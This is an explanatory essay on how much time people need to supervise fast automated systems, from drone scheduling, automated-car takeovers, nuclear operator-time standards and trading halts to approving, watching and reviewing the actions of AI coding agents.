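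When the planning program finds a schedule that scores higher than the current one, it can alert the operator with a lit button and a sound. The operator can then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or try to change the new one. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) allowed these prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could also open the comparison at any time. If they ignored a prompt, the vehicles continued with the last approved plan, so a slow operator risked a worse mission rather than a crash.

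More frequent prompts increased the operators' workload and reduced the performance of the whole system. Reviewing plans takes time away from the operator's other work, such as identifying targets, which the program can't do alone. If each review took 10 seconds, for example, reviews would take a third of the operator's time at the shortest interval but only a twelfth at the longest.

*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), a follow-up study, found that at least a third of the operators did not keep to the interval they were given. Operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds, possibly because they were bored. Compared with operators who followed the prompts, those who ignored them and replanned rapidly had a higher workload, and their vehicles achieved less.

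Ignoring the prompts may not have caused all of this difference, because the operators chose how to respond. People who played video games tended to cooperate more with the software, and they may have been better at the task anyway. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude to drones. About 35% of the participants said the planning program frustrated them, and an operator who is already doing badly has more reason to be frustrated and override it.

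### Letting operators set the interval

In the follow-up, 29 operators could use a dial to set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each ran three 15-minute missions, one for each starting interval.

| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who changed it | 17 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Typical (median) interval during the mission | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
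| Targets found, and time spent tracking them | lowest | higher | higher |
| Hostile targets destroyed | fewer | most | fewer |

Most operators stayed close to the interval they started with, even though changing it took one turn of a dial, so the designer's default had a strong influence. But their workload no longer depended on the starting interval. Clare and colleagues credit the dial for this, but every operator had used the simulation before and there was no comparison group without a dial, so practice may also have helped.

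The poor results at 30 seconds are harder to explain than those in the first experiment. Operators replanned about equally often and were about equally busy whichever interval they started with, so overwork cannot explain the difference. The frequent alerts may have broken operators' concentration even when they did not respond to them. Or the missions may have differed in difficulty. Each operator played three scenarios, and Clare and colleagues do not say whether they rotated these among the starting intervals. The intervals operators chose were also unrelated to how well they did.

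The best pace may depend on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier paper by Maere, Clare and Cummings that apparently describes the same experiment, reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking.

### How many machines can one person run?

The interval between prompts also limits how many machines a person can look after. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich developed a simple estimate of this number. They imagine a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It travels in the direction the user sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits.

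Neglect time is how long the robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going again. The robot therefore takes up a fraction of the user's time equal to interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time). If it takes up a seventh, the user can run seven robots. In general:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, one user can run seven machines. After starting the first, the user can attend to the six others for 20 seconds each and return to the first just as it stops.

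If each machine can instead work without attention for only 12 seconds, the answer drops to 1.6. A user with two machines returns to each one every 40 seconds. In that time, each machine works for 32 seconds, 20 with the user's attention and 12 without, and stands idle for 8. Two machines that each work 80% of the time are equivalent to 1.6 machines working constantly. Having seven would not help, because each would work for only 32 of every 140 seconds, which again adds up to 1.6.

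Suppose the machines became ten times as fast, cutting the neglect time from 120 seconds to 12. Each machine would still cover the same distance between stops. The user could still give only one instruction every 20 seconds, so the fleet would cover no more ground in an hour than the seven slow machines did. Two fast machines could replace the seven slow ones because the user would now be the bottleneck, as can happen to someone running many AI agents. As Olsen and Goodrich point out, slowing the machines down again would lengthen the neglect time without getting more done.

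To get more done, the user needs machines that achieve more with each instruction. A robot that can find its way around a tree, for example, stops less often. But a more capable machine may also need more elaborate instructions. If a machine runs for 240 seconds but takes 60 seconds to instruct, one person can run only five of them, compared with seven of the simpler kind.

Both quantities in the formula depend on the user as well as the machine. A user who doesn't trust a robot will check on it sooner, and a user who sees it heading into a dead end will step in before it stops. Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking, which doesn't show up in the control inputs. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how many robots a person could keep active and how long each one stayed active, and calculated the interaction time from those figures.

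Interaction time also grows with the number of machines, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. If every additional machine adds 2 seconds to each visit, the user in the first example can run only five machines instead of seven. Some tasks also need fewer machines than the user could run. For example, if there are only two targets to reach, a third robot has nothing to do.

### Machines that wait in a queue

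The basic formula assumes that each machine needs help just when the user has finished with the previous one. In practice, two machines will sometimes need help together, and one of them has to wait. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell start from the same formula and correct it for such delays. The correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

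number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If machines wait an average of 20 seconds, the estimate falls from 7 machines to 4. A waiting machine takes none of the operator's time, but it is not doing its job, so the corrected figure is a better guide to how many machines can work properly.

The waiting time depends on the number of machines, so a designer cannot simply look it up, but standard queueing theory can estimate it roughly. Suppose that neglect and interaction times still average 120 and 20 seconds but vary widely at random, both following exponential distributions.

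| Machines | Average wait for attention | Number the corrected formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 seconds | 4.9 |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 4.3 |
| 7 | 32 seconds | 3.3 |

The limit allows at most four machines. With seven, a machine waits an average of 32 seconds, even though the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time. This happens because several machines sometimes wait at once, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to deal with them.

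Even this calculation assumes that the machines need help independently. A storm, a lost radio link or an error in shared software can stop them all at once. If all seven machines need help at the same moment, the operator finishes with the first after 20 seconds and the last after 140. If each machine will be damaged unless the operator finishes with it within 70 seconds, the operator can save three of the seven, and would have to work twice as fast to save them all.

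The average neglect time does not reflect this, because it can be the same whether the calls come one by one or all together. The estimate also treats the machines as identical. In an emergency, one vehicle may need only a new route while another is about to fly into a hillside. If the operator takes calls in order of arrival, the second vehicle may have to wait behind the first. Picking out the urgent call is also hard. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) note that people's cognitive limits make it difficult to manage attention well when the workload is high and the situation uncertain.

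*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a report for Boeing by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), examines how better automation can shorten these waits. A single command that puts every vehicle into a safe holding pattern would help most when all the calls have one cause. The operator could give it in a few seconds and then deal with the vehicles one at a time. However, the operator would have to think of it before starting on the first vehicle, and participants in TNO's ship experiment tended to finish diagnosing one fault before stabilising the others.

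### Taking back the wheel

The driver of an automated car has only one machine to attend to, so there is no queue. The difficulty is the interaction time, because a driver who has been looking at a screen must first find out what is happening on the road while the car keeps moving.

*Take over!*, a 2013 study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, tested how much warning such a driver needs. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees sat in a car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it gave a warning. During the drive, they worked on a demanding visual task on a screen, which for half of them was a handheld tablet.

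After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and a symbol lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident in the driver's own lane. The driver could brake or move to the middle lane, which was otherwise empty. Half of the drivers got the warning 5 seconds before they would have hit the wreck, and the other half got it 7 seconds before. A separate group faced the same situation while driving manually, without a warning tone.

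After exclusions, the comparison included 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the accident at 120 km/h | 167 metres | 233 metres |
| Automated car: average time until braking | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| Automated car: average time until steering | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
| Automated car: average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
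| Manual driving: average peak acceleration | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less time reacted faster. Those who braked did so about a second sooner after the shorter warning, so drivers with the longer warning used about half of their two extra seconds by reacting later. Kerstholt's students likewise worked faster under pressure and waited longer when they had time. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that average takeover times were shorter in urgent situations and longer when drivers were holding a device.

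Drivers in the 5-second group had to react faster to be able to stop before the wreck. A car braking hard from 120 km/h, at 8 m/s², needs 69 metres to stop, so a driver with a 5-second warning has to start braking within 2.9 seconds. The average driver in the 5-second group did so with less than a second to spare. A driver who took 3.1 seconds, the average in the other group, would have had to steer around the wreck.

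### A quick response is not yet good control

How quickly a driver first touches the brake or turns the wheel does not show whether they have understood the situation. In both groups, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The experimenters had left it empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle there could have led to accidents even with the longer warning.

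The drivers of the automated car manoeuvred roughly, with peak accelerations two to three times as high as those of the manual drivers. Peak acceleration combines braking and sideways forces, and high values mean that the tyres are close to losing their grip. With the 5-second warning, three drivers were overwhelmed and either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

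Lack of time does not fully explain this. After their first response, drivers with a 7-second warning had more time left than manual drivers who saw the accident 5 seconds ahead, yet they reached about twice the acceleration. The manual drivers had been watching the road, so they already knew roughly where the other vehicles were. They also reacted in about half the time, although no tone alerted them. However, the comparison rests on only five manual drivers who remained in the 5-second group. One of them began to move 3.7 seconds before the accident came into view, either by chance or because the driver had somehow anticipated it.

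The evidence is mixed on whether two more seconds of warning improved control. Drivers with the longer warning braked less and checked their mirrors and blind spots more often, but their peak acceleration was not significantly lower. With 28 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Braking can be sensible when the driver does not yet know what to do. Like half-closing the valve on the water tank, it gains time, which the driver can use to look around. On a motorway, it also moves some of the danger to the vehicles behind, whose drivers have no warning.

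### Designing for the slow driver

An average reaction time of 2 or 3 seconds is a poor basis for choosing the length of a warning, since many drivers take longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton watched 26 people aged 20 to 52 take control of a simulated automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which advises designers to look at the range of times instead of the average.

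Drivers faced no imminent danger, so they could finish what they were doing and take over when they felt ready. The slowest driver might have taken over sooner in an emergency. But the times were probably shorter than they would be on a real journey, because requests to take over came after only 30 to 45 seconds of automated driving, which left little time for a driver's attention to drift far from the road. A driver who has been reading for an hour may well need longer.

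At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, so it would have to recognise a problem from that distance to warn such a driver in time. This may be possible for a motorway exit or roadworks marked on a map, but not for an accident hidden behind another vehicle. Gold and colleagues note that the time drivers need matters to the engineers who decide how far the sensors must reach and how fast the automated car may go.

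If the sensors cannot reach further, the car can drive more slowly. With 233 metres of clear view, the driver gets 7 seconds at 120 km/h and 10.5 seconds at 80 km/h. The lower speed also cuts the braking distance by more than half. The car can also start braking gently as soon as it gives the warning. In the 5-second situation, steady braking at 3 m/s² would delay the collision until 7.6 seconds after the warning, even if the driver did nothing.

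## Nuclear plants and stock exchanges: rules that set aside time for people

A designer who limits a car's speed to suit slow drivers treats human decision time as an engineering quantity, like braking distance. Nuclear engineers have treated decision time this way since at least the early 1980s. They may rely on operators for a safety task only if the operators will have enough time to do it. Otherwise, a machine must do it. Stock exchanges instead added automatic pauses, because trading had become too fast for anyone to supervise trade by trade.

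### How long a control-room team needs

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, a small team in the control room has to diagnose the event. Risk analysts use a time-reliability curve to estimate the chance that the team has still not done so after a given time, such as 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

The best-known curve is in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. Its standard values for a single event are as follows.

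| Time since the first clear signs | Chance that the team has not diagnosed the event | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | certain | |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 300 |
| about a day | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,000 |

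Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra 10 minutes cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, so a faster event is much more dangerous. If an event that normally leaves 30 minutes developed twice as fast and left only 15, the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 30. Extra time helps less after the first 30 minutes, as the next tenfold reduction takes another 30 minutes and the one after that takes a day.

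The figures come mainly from expert judgment. Few data were available for the handbook, and of those, many dated from the 1960s and most came from outside the nuclear industry. The round powers of ten reflect this, as do ranges in which the highest value is at least a hundred times the lowest.

*Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) describes the shortage of objective data as a major obstacle. The researchers timed operators in training simulators and compared the results with records of real events. They concluded that time alone is a poor basis for deciding which tasks to give operators.

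### Too late or simply wrong

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now uses other methods. Many of its older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and NRC staff acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions.

The staff's current guide, NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers two methods. In SPAR-H, the analyst starts with a standard error probability for a diagnosis or an action and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and the time available. The newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates two chances of failure separately:

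- *P*c is the chance that the team fails for some reason other than lack of time. It may miss a signal, misunderstand the situation, choose the wrong response, carry it out badly or coordinate badly with other teams.
- *P*t is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, given that the analyst knows neither exactly. In other words, it is the probability of a speed mismatch.

The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t).

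Suppose a team needs 15 minutes on average, its times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and *P*c is 1%.

| Time available | Chance of being too late | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | practically none | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | less than 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 20 minutes | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 50.5% |

If a plant gives this team 15 minutes, the average time the team needs, the team will respond too late in about half of cases. Increasing the time from 15 to 30 minutes removes nearly all of the danger, but increasing it from 30 to 60 makes almost no difference, because the remaining failures aren't caused by lateness. On the Sandia curve, the chance of failure keeps falling for a full day.

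The NRC guide warns against relying on such low figures. At Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, the operators had many hours and still made mistakes. When there is plenty of time, the main worry is that an early mistake will prevent the operators from taking the right action. The guide therefore recommends putting the chance of a single human failure no lower than 1 in 100,000. An analyst who uses a figure as low as 1 in a million has to show, among other things, that the response is well practised, that there are many signs of the need to act, and that the operators have little else to do.

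A similar problem arises when a plant relies on two human actions in a row. If each fails once in 1,000 times, multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in a million. But operators who have misunderstood the event may get both actions wrong for the same reason, like the fixated anaesthetists who kept returning to their first diagnosis. New information or a different crew can correct the misunderstanding, but more time alone may not. According to the guide, a change of shift may make a large difference where 10 more minutes may make none.

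The newer methods still use some expert judgment. NRC's panel of experts supplied the error probabilities for a related NRC method, which covers events in a plant running at power.

### When a plant may rely on its operators

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) turned the idea of a minimum time into a design standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), helps designers decide whether they may leave a safety action to an operator. If they may not, they must provide an automatic system or redesign the plant.

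Kozinsky and colleagues describe how a draft standard on the same question, ANSI N660, worked. The designer would:

1. estimate the time from the start of the event until the plant exceeds a design limit;
2. subtract the time the safety equipment and the plant itself need to respond;
3. subtract the time before the first alarm;
4. check whether the remainder is long enough for the operators, and automate the action if it is not.

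Suppose a pipe breaks and the plant will reach its limit in 30 minutes. Emergency cooling needs 6 minutes to take effect, and the first alarm sounds after 1 minute, which leaves 23 minutes for the operators. If the standard sets aside 20 minutes for diagnosis and 2 for operating the controls, the designer may rely on the operators to start the cooling. If a larger break would bring the plant to its limit in 25 minutes, they would have only 18 minutes, and a machine must start the cooling.

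The draft allowed operators more time for rare, severe accidents than for events that happen about once a year. In a severe accident, operators are under more stress and less familiar with the procedure, so they need longer to be equally reliable. An earlier report in the same research programme had divided the response to an accident into phases, beginning with shock, when operators take no useful action.

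The 1994 edition of ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* calculates separate minimum times that the design must provide for diagnosing a problem and for operating the controls. According to the summary published by GlobalSpec, these minimums do not set how quickly operators should act in practice. An operator who understands the problem two minutes into a 20-minute interval need not wait for the rest of it to pass. Some countries use a simpler rule. In Germany, for instance, automatic systems must handle an accident without help from the operators for the first 30 minutes.

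Kozinsky and colleagues thought the draft standard inadequate because enough time does not guarantee success, even though too little may guarantee failure. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track the required times. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

A plant can also reduce the time operators need to respond. When Kozinsky and colleagues wrote their report, the industry was introducing procedures based on symptoms. Under the older procedures, operators had to identify the accident before they could look up what to do. With the new ones, they can respond to a sign such as a falling water level without first finding the cause. Engineers have worked out the actions in advance, so the operators do not have to guess.

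### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Their account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's main times, in New York time.

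| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and then starts to rise |
| from about 2:45 | Buyers disappear from the market in many individual shares |
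| 2:51 | The fund manager's program stops selling |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rate would have been safe if high volume had meant many willing buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the traders then doubled the volume by reselling to one another, it would sell 3,600, even though there were no new buyers.

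How much blame the fund manager deserves depends on how the fund's share of the selling is measured. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed. But much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. By 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 more contracts than they had bought. The fund accounted for about 35,000 of these, or 44%. Investors who wanted to increase their holdings had bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000.

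CME's safeguard pauses trading when stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, could trigger one another. Slides for a joint meeting of the two regulators (SEC, 2010) show the rebound starting with this five-second pause. Drum (2010) quotes the report's finding that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

It is hard to say how much of this people did. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints a passage in which the regulators' staff thought a pause gives traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. In five seconds, a trader can cancel an order but can hardly find out why the market is falling. Drivers in a simulator took two or three seconds just to start braking for an accident they could see. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the chain of automatic selling and letting new buy orders accumulate.

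One event is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. CME also had a reason to praise its safeguard. But the price began to recover within seconds of the pause, and the fund manager's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards, so the end of that selling did not start the recovery.

The pause did not protect the market in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price movement, so that staff could check for errors and assess the risk. This was sensible for each firm, but trading continued without them, and few orders to buy remained to match the orders to sell. Some shares traded at a cent because the only offers left were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades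 at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. A pause for the whole market avoids this problem because it stops the sellers too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of its own faulty software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

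Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

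When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server therefore started sending orders with no working check for when they were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1,500 trades per second. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. If the loss had built up evenly, each minute of delay would have cost about $10 million.

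Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alarms, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

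Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading at full speed. They tried an untested fix, removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without a diagnosis, like the main shut-off in the water tank. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to do this. The threshold for treating a patient before the test results arrive is a rough guide to how readily they should have disconnected it. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business, while taking another 10 minutes to find a serious fault would have cost $100 million. Disconnecting at once would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above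 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%.

An automatic control could have stopped the router much earlier. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any such control. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second that morning, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped it in under a minute. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

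### Limits on orders, price bands and market-wide halts

US rules now provide protection at three levels. The first applies to each broker. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, brokers must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that have a price or size that looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate others. Each broker chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

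This rule was in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had checked that the existing controls worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise. It changed the system involved but did not review whether other systems could send faulty orders.

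The second level covers individual stocks. After the flash crash, regulators introduced trial trading pauses for stocks whose prices moved too far. From 2013, price bands replaced these pauses and prevent trades at extreme prices. The third level stops the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close.

| Protection | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for stocks of large companies, above $3 | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | no trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
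| Price band for most other stocks above $3 | 10% above or below the same average | the same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | no more trading that day |

The bands are wider for cheaper stocks and, in many cases, during the last 25 minutes of the day. Reaching Level 1 or 2 after 3:25 p.m. does not stop trading.

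Each level catches problems that the others miss. Knight's orders did not come close to triggering a market-wide halt. In 75 of the 154 stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Price bands could have paused trading in some of these stocks, but only one at a time and only after Knight had bought or sold many shares. A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked regardless of what happened to prices.

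In the opposite case, thousands of investors may sell in a panic without anyone exceeding a limit or making a mistake. Only a market-wide control can then respond.

### Can a halt make a fall worse?

Some economists argue that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to interrupt, through what they call the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and a fund needs to raise cash within 10 minutes. If the index falls another percentage point, trading will stop for 15 minutes. The fund therefore has a reason to sell at once, even if it would otherwise have waited for a better price. If many investors do the same, their sales push the market towards the halt they are trying to avoid.

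In January 2016, China began using a system that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January, the system's first day in force, and again on 7 January. On the second occasion, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and that half hour included the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the system that evening.

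The two thresholds were unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so investors who wanted to sell had to hurry. In the American system, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence against setting thresholds so close together, but weaker evidence against halts in general. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the Chinese currency.

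The American market-wide halt came into effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

| Date | S&P 500 at the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | down 7% | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | down 7% | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | down 7% or more | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | down 7% | down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it was at the halt. This does not show that the halts failed, because nobody knows how far the market would have fallen without them, and a halt should not prevent a justified fall. Traders could use the 15 minutes to check their positions and find buyers, but not to find out how bad the pandemic would be.

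The market came within about a percentage point of the second threshold on 16 March but never reached it. A strong magnet effect would have pulled the market past the threshold. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the threshold no longer stopped trading during the last 35 minutes of the day.

A more reliable test would compare similar markets with and without a halt while prices are falling towards the threshold. Such comparisons are rare because exchanges usually introduce a halt for everyone at once. The case for a brief pause is strongest when prices are falling because of a technical failure or a temporary lack of buyers, as in the E-mini, because new buy orders arrive during the pause. When prices are falling because of bad news, a pause helps less, and investors have more reason to sell before it begins.

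### Protecting the system or stopping it

The nuclear rule and the trading halt both give people time to think. The nuclear rule relies on automatic protection to keep the plant safe in the meantime, while the trading halt stops trading.

Engineers cannot simply pause a reactor. Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to produce heat and will melt without cooling. Automatic systems must therefore keep the pumps running while the operators think. These systems can do this because engineers know in advance what the reactor needs during most accidents.

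Nobody can tell a computer in advance what a company's shares should cost during a panic, so an exchange has no equivalent action to automate. But it can halt trading for 15 minutes without doing too much harm. Anyone who stops an AI agent partway through a task or pauses the training of an AI model also needs to know whether the system is safe while paused.

Automatic protection does not work if people misread the situation and override it. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators then reduced the flow because they believed the reactor contained too much water, but it was losing water through a valve that had stuck open. More time before they had to act would not have prevented this, because they acted too soon on a wrong diagnosis.

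A trading halt has a different weakness. It ends at a fixed time whether or not anyone has understood the problem, and it doesn't undo what happened before it. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, it would already have held about $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they accumulated at the average rate. Its staff would then have had time to think about the software, but the value of those positions would have kept changing as trading continued.

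## Coding and research agents: approving, watching and reviewing fast work

A coding agent asked to "fix the login page" opens files, changes them, runs programs and checks the results, often taking only seconds per action. Users of AI agents can often approve each action in advance, whereas an exchange can halt trading but does not have a person approve each trade. Users can also watch the agent and interrupt it, or let it finish and review the work afterwards.

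### Approving, watching and reviewing

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions of 3 seconds each, and the 120th action deletes the wrong folder.

| What the user does | Length of the job | What has happened by the time the user reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 10 seconds approving each action | 43 minutes | nothing, if the user refuses the deletion |
| Watches, and needs 8 seconds to notice and press stop | 10 minutes | the deletion and one more action |
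| Reviews the finished work | 10 minutes, plus the review | the deletion and 80 more actions |

Approving each action is a judgment-oriented strategy because the user looks before anything happens, while reviewing afterwards is action-oriented. Like acting first in the athlete task, reviewing afterwards works well only if mistakes are easy to see and do no lasting harm. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore a deleted file in seconds once they notice it is missing. But they cannot take back an e-mail to a customer, and they will not restore a file if they never notice that the agent has damaged it.

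The first row of the table assumes that the user still reads the 120th request as carefully as the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approving a general plan takes much less time, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who sees only the plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a command that carries it out.

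Practitioners vary widely in how closely they supervise agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee described almost abandoning review when a delivery was due. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At 3 seconds a step, a person would intervene at least every half minute, which is as often as the busiest drone operators received prompts.

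### What users of Claude Code do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
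| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than by approving every action. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is partly a side effect of turning approvals off, because users who no longer approve each action can't refuse a bad one and have to interrupt the agent to stop it. The records also don't show how many mistakes users let through under either approach.

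Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. They stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions.

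The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly will often find the work finished. Watching matters more in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The agent can also stop to ask a question, which saves the user from having to notice the problem, but it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it.

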